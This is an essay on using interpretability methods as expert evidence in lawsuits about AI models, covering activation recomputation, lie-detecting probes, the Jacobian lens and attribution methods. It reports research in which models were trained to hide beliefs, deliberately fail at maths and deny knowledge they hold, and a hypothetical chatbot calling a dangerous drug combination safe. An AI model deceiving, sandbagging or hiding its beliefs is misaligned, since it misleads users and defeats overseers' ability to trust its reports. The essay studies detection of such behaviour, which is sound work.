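# Interpretability Analysis of AI Models as Expert Evidence in Court

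## What would an expert examine inside a model, and what would it be meant to prove?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a trained model's behaviour by examining the numbers inside it. An expert witness could use it to testify about why a model produced a particular text, or about how the model tends to behave. A family might sue over advice that a chatbot gave their son, or a publisher over a passage that matches one of its novels. Both sides will usually have at least some of the model's input and output, but disagree about how the input led to the output.

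Asking a model about its internal states does not settle what they are, because its reply is another output of the process in dispute. According to *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), a philosophical paper on whether a machine's reports about itself can count as evidence, researchers would have to look inside the model and identify a state without relying on the reports it is supposed to explain. They would then have to change that state while keeping the prompt fixed, and see whether the reports change too.

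### How a model turns text into probabilities

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers from a fixed table. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, has 36 layers. Cankaya (2026) reproduced its arithmetic down to the last bit in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*. Each layer contains an attention step, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward network, which transforms the list at each position separately. After the last layer, an output stage converts the result into one score for every token in the model's vocabulary.

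The numbers that define all these operations are the weights. Training fixes them, and they stay the same whoever uses the model and whatever that person types. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the layers compute for one particular text. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give the relation as a recursion. In slightly simplified notation, with x for the input, θ for the weights and L for the number of layers:

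a₀ = x, and aₗ = fₗ(aₗ₋₁, θ) for l = 1, …, L

Each layer computes its activations from the weights and the previous layer's activations, and the last set is the output. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has about eight billion weights and 32 layers. Each layer produces 4,096 numbers per token, so an exchange of 1,000 tokens yields about 131 million activations, counting only the layer outputs. These activations are unlabeled, so an expert needs a method for determining what they mean, and the reliability of the testimony depends on the reliability of that method.

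The software converts scores to probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For a toy vocabulary of three tokens with scores of 4.0, 2.5 and 0.7, the powers are 54.6, 12.2 and 2.0. They add up to 68.8, so the probabilities are roughly 79%, 18% and 3%.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes a language model, which only returns a probability distribution, from a language model system, which is the software around the model. The system picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next token.

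### Recomputing a past exchange

Servers normally discard activations soon after the answer is complete, so logs are unlikely to contain them. An expert who has the stored weights and the recorded tokens of the whole exchange can recover them by running the question and answer through the model as a single input, without generating new text, and saving the activations at every layer and position. This works because attention in these models doesn't use later tokens, so the activations at the 200th token depend only on the first 200 tokens. At each position in the recorded answer, the expert therefore gets the numbers from which the model originally computed its probabilities for the next token.

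Rounding is the best-studied cause of a failed match. The graphics processors (GPUs) that run most models round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The order depends on the chip, the software and the batch size (the number of requests the server processes together). Cankaya ran several families of open models repeatedly and got bit-identical results whenever the chip model, software versions, compression format, division of work between chips and batch size all matched. Results also matched across two physical cards of the same chip model, and the content of the other requests in the batch made no difference. Some compressed models were an exception because their software added partial results in whatever order they arrived.

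An exact match is hard to achieve. Cankaya lists one-pass processing of an answer that the server originally produced token by token as one of the smaller sources of rounding difference. An expert who needs an exact match would therefore have to feed in the recorded tokens one at a time. The expert may not need the original chip, because Cankaya also predicted every bit of a GPU's computation with an emulator that runs on an ordinary processor. However, the full-model test covered only the small Qwen model.

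*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) tested whether rounding would change an expert's conclusion. Khatri trained 768 probes, small classifiers that predict a property of the text from a model's activations, on three open models with four to eight billion weights. He applied each probe to activations computed at other batch sizes and numerical precisions. When the model processed the same text, only 0.076% of individual classifications changed. At the highest of the three precisions, with only the batch size varied, none changed in 201,960 comparisons.

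The results were very different when Khatri had the models generate new text. In bfloat16, a common low-precision number format, changing only the batch size made two runs diverge by the 20th token in 25% of cases, even though the software always chose the most probable token rather than sampling at random. When the texts diverged, probe verdicts changed 12.9% of the time. An expert who gives the model the original prompt again and studies the new answer may therefore be studying an answer the model never gave in the case. Recomputation over the recorded text avoids this problem.

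Khatri's probes classified film reviews by sentiment and detected spam, which are easier tasks than detecting deception or intent. They still misjudged between 13% and 26% of the film reviews under matching conditions, so rounding added almost no error compared with the probes' ordinary mistakes. A lawyer challenging such testimony would do better to question the probe's accuracy than the effects of rounding.

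Compressed weights are a more serious problem. Providers often serve a quantized copy of a model, with its weights rounded to fewer bits to save memory and time. If the provider served a 4-bit copy but hands over the original, the expert will examine a slightly different model, and Cankaya found that compression format and numerical precision shift the results more than any other factor. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking whether a provider really ran the model it claims, describes compact fingerprints of the activations that can reveal 4-bit compression from two output tokens, with an AUC above 0.999. (AUC is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen compressed run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one.) This works only if the provider saved the fingerprints when it ran the model. Without them, detecting the compression takes up to 300 output tokens and requires knowing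 how the software drew them.

Missing text does more damage than either, and careful numerical work cannot repair it. Many current models write pages of reasoning before they answer, and the provider may neither show nor keep those pages. The model used that reasoning, along with the question, to compute the probabilities for its answer. If the expert reruns the model without it, the resulting activations belong to a text that the model never processed. The same problem arises with the operator's hidden instructions, documents that a search tool fetched and the results of earlier actions. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha et al., 2026) observes that serving pipelines, retrieval stores and traces of agents' actions dominate contemporary incidents, so this gap will not be rare. Whether the expert can recover the missing text depends largely on which records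 the provider keeps.

Many chatbots use a filter, a separate classifier that checks the question or the answer and can block a reply or replace it with a stock refusal. The record of a conversation may therefore contain text that the main model did not write. If the filter let a dangerous answer through, part of the failure lies outside the main model's weights, and an expert would have to examine the filter too.

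### Explaining a probability and explaining a draw

Suppose a chatbot's answer turned harmful at one identifiable token, the third in the toy example above, and recomputation shows the model gave this token a probability of 0.03. To choose a token, the software might generate a random number between 0 and 1. It would take the first token if the number is below 0.79, the second if it is between 0.79 and 0.97, and the third if it is higher. In this case the number was 0.98.

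An expert can use the activations to investigate why the harmful token had a score of 0.7. Its probability would have been under 0.1% with a score of −3, so something in the prompt or the weights made it at least 30 times more likely than that, and experts use interpretability methods to try to find the cause. Nothing inside the model explains why the random number was 0.98, and the software would have picked a different token 97 times out of 100 from the same state. A witness therefore claims too much by testifying that the model wrote the harmful word because of some feature in its activations. The feature may explain why the word had a 3% chance of being picked, but it was picked on that occasion by chance.

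If the provider saved the seed, the starting value from which software generates its random numbers, an expert can repeat the draw. *DiFR* relies on this. When the seed is known, a provider has very little room to depart from the correct output without detection. A repeated draw confirms that nobody tampered with the answer, but it doesn't explain why the model gave it.

The 3% also depends on a setting called temperature, which the operator chooses. The software divides all scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the toy numbers are unchanged. At 0.5, the harmful token's probability drops to about 0.13%, and at 0, the software always takes the top token, so the harmful one would never appear. If one company trained the model and another set the temperature, they may well dispute who is responsible for the 3%.

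An answer also contains many tokens, and chance affects some more than others. Once the software has drawn the harmful token, the model computes the rest of the answer from text that includes it. If the harmful token had a probability of 0.03 and each of the next ten had a probability of 0.9, the whole phrase had a probability of about 1% (0.03 × 0.9¹⁰), mostly because the first token was unlikely. A useful expert report would give the probability of every token and mark where the answer could easily have gone another way.

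A small probability can matter more in law than a single draw. If 100 people type the same prompt and each has a 3% chance of receiving the harmful token, the chance that at least one of them receives it is about 95%, so a company with millions of users can hardly blame bad luck. A plaintiff has a harder case if she must show that better training would have spared her in particular. If better training would have cut the probability from 3% to 1%, it would have prevented two thirds of such outputs, and a court that decides on the balance of probabilities might accept that as enough. But nobody can show that hers would have been among those prevented. Even the saved random number does not settle this, because whether 0.98 still selects the harmful token depends on the order in which the software happens to list the tokens.

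### What the expert might claim

An expert could draw three different conclusions from the same activations. The first is that the activations carried certain information, for instance that a statement was false. The second is that some part of the prompt or the model made this output more likely. The third is that the model has a stable tendency to behave this way under certain conditions.

These conclusions need different evidence, and Joshi and colleagues explain why using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ranking of questions as associational (do A and B occur together?), interventional (does changing A change B?) and counterfactual (in this very case, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence for a claim at one rank does not establish a claim at the next. They use the example of refusal, when a model declines a request. If activations at some layer predict refusals, a researcher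 may say that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer produces it, since an earlier layer could be causing both the activations and the refusals. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may claim an effect under the tested conditions, but not that this is the mechanism of refusal, nor that the effect will hold against new tricks to bypass refusal. A counterfactual claim would identify which change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt with which it wrongly complied. Joshi and colleagues consider such claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

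Lawsuits are often about single events, and the usual test for factual causation asks whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. *Black is the new orange* (Padovan, Martins and Reed, 2022), a study of liability for AI systems, sets out this test along with the further requirement in English negligence law that the type of damage was reasonably foreseeable. An expert who alters an activation and sees the harmful output disappear has shown how the model behaves when that activation is different. The court needs to know whether the output would have appeared if the company had trained, tested or warned differently, and answering that takes further evidence about what different training would have done to the activation. Grozdanovski, a legal scholar who examined national case law on harm from AI systems, found that courts often cannot have the black box opened and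 ask for expert evidence on the causal link instead, so there is at least a demand for such testimony.

A product defect claim depends more on how the model is disposed to behave, and proving it may not require examining the model's internals. Padovan and colleagues imagine a face-recognition door lock that lets in a burglar, who robs the house and sets it on fire. Under English strict liability, it is usually enough to show that the product did not work as it should, whatever the reason. Brazilian consumer law also requires proof that the defect caused the damage, and Padovan and colleagues think this makes an explanation after the event necessary. In many US states, a plaintiff who challenges a product's design must also identify a reasonable alternative, and an interpretability expert might help show that a safer version was feasible.

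The difference between what a model represents and what causes its decisions is especially important in discrimination cases. A hiring model's activations may carry an applicant's likely ethnicity, inferred from a name or an address, without that information affecting the ranking. A claim of differential treatment therefore needs proof that the model used the information, not just that the information was there. If the complaint is that the model disadvantages a group, however it works internally, the plaintiff can start from statistics on its decisions.

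In a copyright dispute, an expert would try to determine whether the model produced a particular passage from a stored trace of the plaintiff's book or arrived at similar words independently. The plaintiff may also claim that the weights themselves contain enough of the book to count as a copy. The model's tendency to continue long extracts word for word may be more persuasive evidence of that than any single activation. A record of what the company put into the training data could answer part of the question about what caused the passage, with less work.

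What a developer knew is a separate question from what the model represented, though the two are easy to confuse. In B2C2 v Quoine, a dispute about cryptocurrency trades, the Singapore International Commercial Court had to determine what a party knew and intended when its software traded without human involvement. The court looked to the programmer's state of mind. SCL's *Explainable machine learning*, an article about the case, gives reasons why this approach may not suit decisions made by machine learning. The difficulty is that no programmer wrote the rule the model followed. A probe that detects "this is dangerous" in a model's activations does not show whether anyone at the company was aware of the danger. If the company's own staff had run that probe before release and read the result, it would be very good evidence of their awareness, but as an ordinary documentary record.

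### The judge's gate and the first forensic proposals

In a US federal court, the trial judge acts as gatekeeper, deciding whether the jury may hear an expert's opinion, not whether the opinion is right. *AI Takes the Stand*, an article for white-collar defence lawyers, explains that under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence and the Supreme Court's decision in Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993), the side that offers the expert must show that the method is more likely than not reliable. Baker and Hobart (2025), in *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the standard handbook on science for US judges, tell judges to ask whether an AI application is authentic, relevant, reliable and material to the issue at hand. They add that nobody expects a judge to be a coder, but experts are expected to understand their tools. Willkie's *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert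 Opinions to Exclusion* (2025), a law firm's guidance for litigators, says a court may exclude an opinion if the expert relied on an AI tool without understanding how it reaches its output. This matters for interpretability because its tools are often neural networks themselves.

In *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, Baggili and Behzadan (2019) proposed a new discipline based on digital forensics, the recovery of evidence from computers and phones. They defined AI forensics as the scientific and legal tools for extracting, collecting, analysing and reporting digital evidence about failures in AI systems. With admissibility in mind, they cited the four guidelines that courts take from Daubert: whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has a known error rate, whether it has passed peer review, and whether the relevant scientists generally accept it. Their sources of evidence included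 the training process and data, the hardware, the surrounding application and the model itself. For the model, they proposed recording internal values and pointed to earlier work that used activations to detect backdoors, which are behaviours that somebody plants during training and later sets off with a trigger.

The paper sets out a research programme and contains no case or experiment. It acknowledges the main obstacle, which is that a sound account of a failure might require an accurate interpretation of the model's decision process, and research on explanation was "far from solving the problem". Dehghantanha et al. credit the paper with naming the field, but object that its outline of the field predates today's large general-purpose models and says little about the software around a model. *FALC* (2026), a later framework, treats every pairing of an investigative question with a piece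 of evidence as its own field of expertise, and gives low priority to evidence that no existing technique can analyse. By that measure, the forensic value of activations depends on the question and on the method available to answer it.

Padovan and colleagues started from what a court needs to learn, which is what happened, how and why. They wrote that ordinary accident investigation often doesn't establish why. In their main illustration, a human driver swerves at a self-driving car to see how it will react, and the car avoids him by changing lanes and hits a third vehicle. Tyre marks and telemetry can establish the sequence of movements, but not whether the car's software had detected the third vehicle or why it picked that lane. They recommended explanation methods as forensic tools for answering those questions. They also pointed out that such an explanation may hurt the party who asks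 for it, because it can clear the defendant.

Most of the methods they had in mind, however, do not involve activations. LIME, one of their examples, explains a refused loan by inventing applicants similar to the real one, recording what the bank's model decides about each, and fitting a simple model to the results. The simple model may match those decisions for the wrong reasons. Their legal argument also applies to examining activations, but their confidence in the methods does not, because researchers have to validate each technique separately.

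In the same year, according to Dela Cruz (2022) in *ACM FAccT 2022*, Henry Fraser, Rhyle Simcock and Aaron Snoswell argued that an explanation of an AI system is useful in a tort case only so far as it fits the elements of the claim, the specific facts that a plaintiff must prove to win. They applied this to misleading conduct, negligence and safety defects. Their starting point was an Australian case against the hotel booking company Trivago, which Route Fifty's *When self-driving cars crash, who's responsible?* (2022) recounts. The competition regulator accused Trivago of misleading customers about room rates, and had to prove that the rankings the system produced did not match the advertising. The Federal Court set disclosure rules that protected the company's intellectual property, and both sides called experts to explain the ranking algorithm. The regulator's expert did not have full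 access to the system, but produced compelling evidence that its outputs did not fit the promise of the "best price". In April 2022 the court imposed a penalty of 44.7 million Australian dollars.

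## Can a model's activations show what it knew when it answered?

The regulator in the Trivago case could argue from the rankings alone because its claim did not depend on what the system represented internally, but other claims do. Suppose a chatbot told a user that two medicines were safe to take together when they were not. If the model had never learned about the interaction, the answer was a mistake. If its activations carried the correct information while it wrote the opposite, the plaintiff will want to tell the jury that the chatbot knew. Looking for this difference with probes takes little compute, and researchers have tested them on several kinds of lie.

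### Building a probe

An expert who wants a lie-detecting probe starts with answers that somebody has already labelled honest or deceptive. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, added 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration to a standard training set. The expert runs each answer through the model and saves the activations at one layer, often averaging them over the tokens of the answer. This gives one list of numbers, h, per answer. Training then searches for a list of coefficients w, one per activation, and a constant b that make the following formula match the labels as closely as possible:

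p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

w·h is the sum of each activation multiplied by its coefficient. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any number z into a number between 0 and 1. With three toy activations of 2, −1 and 0.5, coefficients of 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4, and a constant of −0.5, z is 0.6 and p is about 0.65.

The expert also has to choose a threshold above which the probe flags an answer as deceptive. Moustafa and colleagues used 0.5, at which the probe would flag the toy answer. They left for future work the question of how often the probe flags honest answers as deceptive. Other researchers set the threshold so that the probe flags only 1% of a model's answers to ordinary instructions.

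Finally, the expert tests the probe on labelled answers that were not used to train it. A layer can produce thousands of activations per token, and when these outnumber the training examples, many different choices of w fit the training labels. Some of those choices will fail on new answers. A held-out test detects this failure only for answers like those in the training set, so a probe can pass the test and still fail on a different kind of lie.

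### Information that is present but perhaps unused

A probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019) made this point early, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, arguing that a probe's results depend on the probe itself as well as the activations it is trained on. For example, a probe that sorts words into nouns and verbs may just memorise that "walk" is a verb, as *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains.

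Their remedy, the control task, gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps that label wherever the word occurs. The researcher trains a second probe on these labels. The model cannot have learned them, so the second probe's accuracy measures how much a probe can learn by itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the resulting measure:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

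If a probe scored 97% on the real task and 90% on the random one, its selectivity would be only seven points, and the 97% would be much less impressive than it looked. Hewitt and Liang found that simple linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but criticises the use of control tasks for this. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has the same label throughout a control task, so the best strategy on the control task is simply to memorise each word's label.

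High selectivity is evidence that the information is in the activations, but the model may not have used it. In the medicines case, early layers might combine the two drug names in a way that lets a probe read "dangerous", while later layers compute the answer from other information, such as signs that the user hopes for a yes. If the expert changes the activations along the probe's direction and the answer changes too, that is evidence that the model used the information. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) lists work from 2021 onwards on whether a probe's accuracy implies that the model uses the information, so opposing counsel will have literature to cite.

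### How deception probes have performed

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on pairs of prompts, one calling for honesty and the other for deception. They reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a 1% false alarm rate. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving rebuilt the probe at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body. They could reproduce the result only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The code set the threshold for flagging an answer using the scores of individual tokens, but the probe judges an answer by its average token score. When they set the threshold using average scores, the share of lies caught in role-play scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

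Cooney and colleagues then tested the same kind of probe on 31 open models, using trivia questions. They counted an answer as a lie if a prompt pushed the model to lie about a question that it answered correctly under a neutral prompt. The probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.84. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5.)

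Lies that models learned in training were much harder to detect. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender or a habit of deliberately failing at maths. They kept only lies where the model's written reasoning stated the hidden belief and its visible answer denied it. They also checked whether the belief affected other tasks. One model, trained to believe that the user was a woman, used feminine French verb forms when translating her sentences but denied knowing her gender when she asked. On these models, the probe's median balanced accuracy dropped from 0.85 to 0.52. A new probe, which reads the activations after the question "did you lie?", dropped from 0.81 to 0.65.

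An AI judge that read the models' written reasoning did best, at 0.82, though it had an advantage because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in that reasoning. If the provider kept the reasoning, a litigant might still learn more from it than from a probe. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

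Most of the other tests use Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open models, which Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie. Moustafa and colleagues tried seven kinds of probe on four of the seven datasets in Liars' Bench. The table gives the AUC of the simplest probe on Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion weights, at an early layer and at a layer two thirds of the way through. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column shows the result for a probe trained on half of the same dataset and tested on the other half.

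| Dataset | What counted as a lie | Early layer | Later layer | Trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | The model claims the opposite of its usual self-description because a prompt tells it to convince the user | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Gender secret | A model trained to believe something about the user's gender denies any such knowledge | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harm pressure, choice | The model picks a different answer to a hazardous question from the one it gives under neutral conditions | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
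| Harm pressure, knowledge | The model denies knowing a hazardous answer that it has been shown to know | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The probe with an AUC of 0.13 was misleading, because it scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies in 87% of comparisons. Such a probe could make an honest answer look like a lie. The choice of layer can also reverse the result, as it did for the harm-pressure choices. The share of lies a probe catches means little without its scores on honest answers. On those same choices, the later-layer probe flagged 76% of the lies, but its AUC of 0.31 shows that it tended to give honest answers even higher scores.

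The last row is closest to what a plaintiff would want to prove, because the lie is a claim not to know. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) found that wording explains much of what probes detect in this dataset. On Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies in the dataset were denials of knowledge. A rule that flags every such denial, without using activations, reaches an AUC of 0.916. High scores from probes trained on the same dataset may therefore also come partly from wording.

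To remove the effect of wording, Al Zami and colleagues compared only replies that consisted of the exact sentence "I do not know the answer." Llama gave this reply 78 times as a lie and 112 times honestly. The researchers then built a "knowledge direction" without using any examples of the model lying. Claude Opus, an AI assistant, wrote 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. The researchers put the same denial after each question. The direction is the average of the activations after the answerable questions minus the average after the unanswerable ones. It separated lies from honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth.

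This is the best design so far for testing whether a model had an answer that it denied having. However, the two sets of questions differ in topic and form, so the direction may partly detect the type of question. A program given only the text of the questions could tell the two sets apart 95% of the time. Claude later wrote more closely matched pairs, which lowered that figure to 86%, and a direction built from these pairs met all the criteria that Al Zami and colleagues had set in advance.

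Errors in the labels add more uncertainty, because some answers labelled as lies may have been correct. The harm-pressure questions come from a public test of hazardous knowledge, and Cooney and colleagues estimate that roughly a third of the test's questions may have wrong or ambiguous answers. When they used another model to check Llama 3.3 70B's harm-pressure choices, its answers differed from the official ones in 34% of the cases labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest.

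### What a flagged answer is worth

Suppose a hypothetical probe flags 95% of deceptive answers and 1% of honest ones. A deceptive answer is then 95 times as likely to be flagged as an honest one. This number is the likelihood ratio. The odds of deception after a flag are the odds before the test multiplied by 95.

If 1 in 1,000 answers is deceptive, then among 100,000 answers the probe will flag 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only about 9% of the flagged answers (95 of 1,094) are deceptive. But if other evidence already puts the probability of deception at 50%, a flag raises it to about 99%.

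The court cannot get the right starting point from the probe. One in 1,000 might suit an answer picked at random from a company's logs, but the answer in a lawsuit is there because something went wrong. How much that raises the odds of deception depends on the rest of the evidence, which is for the judge or jury to weigh. An expert may therefore say how often the probe flags deceptive answers of this kind, how often it flags honest ones, and that it flagged the disputed one. An expert who says that the model was 99% likely to have lied has assumed a starting point without stating it. A probe output of p = 0.99 doesn't justify that claim, because p depends on the proportion of lies in the probe's training set.

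The false-alarm rate has to be measured on answers comparable to the one in dispute. A threshold that flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions may flag far more honest answers about drug overdoses. Al Zami and colleagues tested six detectors, setting the threshold to flag 1% of the honest answers in each dataset. The best result on any model was 47% of lies caught, which gives a likelihood ratio of at most 47. On the models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to lie, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean that a probe with a 1% false-alarm rate caught only about 5% of lies. Its likelihood ratio would be about 5, which would raise a 50% probability that an answer was a lie to about 83%.

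A company that wants to use an unflagged answer in its defence has a similar problem. If the chance of deception was 50% beforehand, the lack of a flag would lower it to about 5% with the hypothetical probe, but only to about 35% with a probe that catches 47% of lies.

### Tools that put activations into words

A probe can answer only the question that the expert trained it on. Newer tools produce words instead, so the expert does not need to guess in advance what the activations might contain. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens and tested it on Anthropic's Claude models. They measure how a small change to the activations at one layer would shift the activations at the last layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 texts, which gives a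 table of numbers, Jₗ, for each layer l. To read an activation hₗ, they multiply it by Jₗ and put the result through the model's usual output stage:

lens(hₗ) = softmax(W · norm(Jₗhₗ))

Here norm rescales the numbers, W turns them into a score for every token, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation would make the model more likely to write, on average across many contexts. An older tool, the logit lens, leaves out Jₗ and works less well in early layers.

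The lens can pick up intermediate results that never appear in the answer. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. In the middle of the sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven".

They also changed the activations to test whether the words shown by the lens affected the model's answer. When they asked the model to think of a sport and name it, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model wrote it. When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby one and left everything else alone, the model wrote "Rugby". Across 14 categories, these swaps moved the new word into the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. They then split a fuller representation of each concept into the part that the lens can express, which accounts for about 6–7% of its variance, and the remainder. Swapping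 the first part worked in 59% of trials, and swapping the remainder worked in 5%.

The lens finds the part of a representation that affects what the model can report, but it misses much of what the model uses. In one test, the model continued a passage that called for an adjective with "unacceptable", although the word "adjective" never appeared in the lens. The word did appear when the model was asked which part of speech came next. A defendant therefore can't prove that a model lacked certain information by showing that the lens did not reveal that information.

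A plaintiff can make the opposite mistake of reading too much into a concept that appears in the lens. In some trials, a topic appeared even when the model was told to ignore it, and merely mentioning a topic could make it appear almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it. If "overdose" appears during a conversation about medicines, the reason may be that the user raised the subject. The lens is also limited to concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues believe it captures the underlying structure only approximately and incompletely.

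Jurors may take these words for a transcript of the model's thoughts. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, introduces the research with an analogy to the difference between conscious thoughts and the automatic brain activity that keeps a person upright. The research paper takes no position on whether the model has any experience. A judge who admits the word lists would do well to have the expert explain that they are averages over 1,000 unrelated texts.

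Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Cooney and colleagues consider them a possible source of evidence about beliefs, but note that getting reliable and general enough results from them is hard in practice. An oracle's answers are also generated text, so an expert would have to validate the oracle as well as the model it describes.

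### From representing to knowing

Kristina Šekrst's *Who Put the I in AI?* sets two requirements that help to show which of these results support a claim about an internal state. Researchers must identify the state independently of the model's reports, then change it while keeping the prompt fixed. She discusses an experiment that built a "consciousness" direction by subtracting the activations for denials of consciousness from those for affirmations. Adding the direction made the model affirm that it was conscious. This shows only that the direction controls the affirmation, because the researchers had defined the direction by the reports it was meant to explain. Much the same objection applies to a probe trained on lies the model was told to tell, since the probe may have learned to recognise the instruction to deceive.

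The knowledge direction does better on the first requirement, since Al Zami and colleagues built it from what the model could answer. But when they tested it on the denials, they only read the activations and didn't change them, so the second requirement is still untested. Šekrst accepts the word swaps by Gurnee and colleagues as a case where a state was identified independently. That seems slightly generous, because the lens defines a concept by its tendency to make the model say the word. She also describes an experiment by Lindsey (2025), who planted known concepts in models' activations and asked whether they noticed anything. The most capable models reported the right concept about 20% of the time under favourable conditions, with almost no false positives. A model's failure to report a state is therefore weak evidence that the state was absent. Confessions can also be wrong, since an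 ordinary Llama 3.3 70B answered yes when Cooney and colleagues asked whether it had a hidden objective.

Even a result that met both requirements would not establish knowledge in the legal sense. Under the Model Penal Code, which many US states have drawn on for their criminal law, a person knows a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it does not. A model's activations may represent "these medicines interact" because the model learned it in training, because the user mentioned the worry, or because the model is writing lines for a character who believes it. Only the first case resembles belief. Cooney and colleagues point out that a role-play prompt may also lead a model to sincerely adopt a false belief, in which case its false statement is not a lie by their definition. A model trained to deny something may also have learned to do so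 automatically, without believing the opposite.

Definitions of lying also differ on whether the model must know the truth at the moment it lies. Liars' Bench counts a model as lying if it gives the correct answer in other contexts. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains its probes on a narrower class, in which the model was also instructed to deceive. Cooney and colleagues require that the model know it is lying in the same context where it lies. Similarly, a doctor may have once learned about a drug interaction without having it in mind while writing a prescription. The broad Liars' Bench definition is the easiest to prove and doesn't require activations, because an expert can ask the stored model the question many times in neutral wording and count the correct answers. Examining the activations is worthwhile only if it shows that the information was also present,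 and in use, when the model wrote the disputed answer.

US law generally attributes to a company what its employees and other agents learn in the course of their work, but no settled rule treats a model as such an agent, so what a model knew may not count as the company's knowledge. Proof that the model represented the danger may still help a negligence claim, which can rest on what the company should have known. If a few neutral questions or a well-tested probe would have shown before release that the model had the correct warning and tended to withhold it, the plaintiff can argue that a careful developer would have run that test.

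## Can an expert show which factor caused an output?

An expert who says that a model used a piece of information is making a causal claim. Suppose that, in the medicines case, two parts of the recorded text might have led the chatbot to call the combination safe: the user's statement that his doctor approved of it, and the operator's hidden instruction to be reassuring. The operator will blame the user's statement, and the user's family will blame the instruction. An expert can work from the outside, estimating how much each part of the input contributed to the output (attribution), or from the inside, changing selected activations to see whether the output changes (intervention).

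### Dividing an output among its inputs

Attribution methods explain a number, such as the model's probability for the word "safe". Call this number f(x), where x is the list of inputs. The simplest method takes the gradient:

gradientᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

The gradient for input i is the rate at which the output would change if input i changed very slightly. Each token enters a language model as a long list of numbers, so the expert has to combine thousands of gradients into one figure per token. The gradient can also be misleading when an output is close to its maximum. If the probability of "safe" is already near 100%, small changes hardly affect it, and even a phrase that mattered a lot gets a gradient near zero.

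Integrated gradients address this by adding up the gradients along a path. The path starts at a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of the information, and ends at the actual input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the outputs for the actual input and the baseline. Researchers call this property completeness.

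Shapley values are also complete. They come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players. The expert adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in output when input i joins. With two inputs there are only two orders, so the value for input 1 is:

φ₁ = ½[v(1) − v(none)] + ½[v(1, 2) − v(2)]

v(1) is the output when only input 1 is present. Ten inputs have more than 3.6 million orders, so SHAP, the most widely used software for this, usually estimates the values.

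Someone also has to decide what it means for an input to be "absent." *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, lists three common choices. The expert can substitute one fixed value, average over values from a reference set, or average only over cases that match the real one in every input still present. The last two generally give different answers unless the inputs are statistically independent. In the chatbot case, the expert could compare the actual output with the output the chatbot gives when the operator's instruction is deleted, replaced with a neutral one, or replaced with instructions that other operators use.

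### Two causes, both present

Let f be 1 if the chatbot calls the combination safe and 0 if it warns the user. Let x₁ be 1 if the doctor's approval is present and 0 if not, and define x₂ the same way for the instruction. Both are present in this case. In one version of the case, the chatbot calls the combination safe only if both are present, so f = x₁x₂. In the other, either is enough, so f = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. The baseline is an input with neither.

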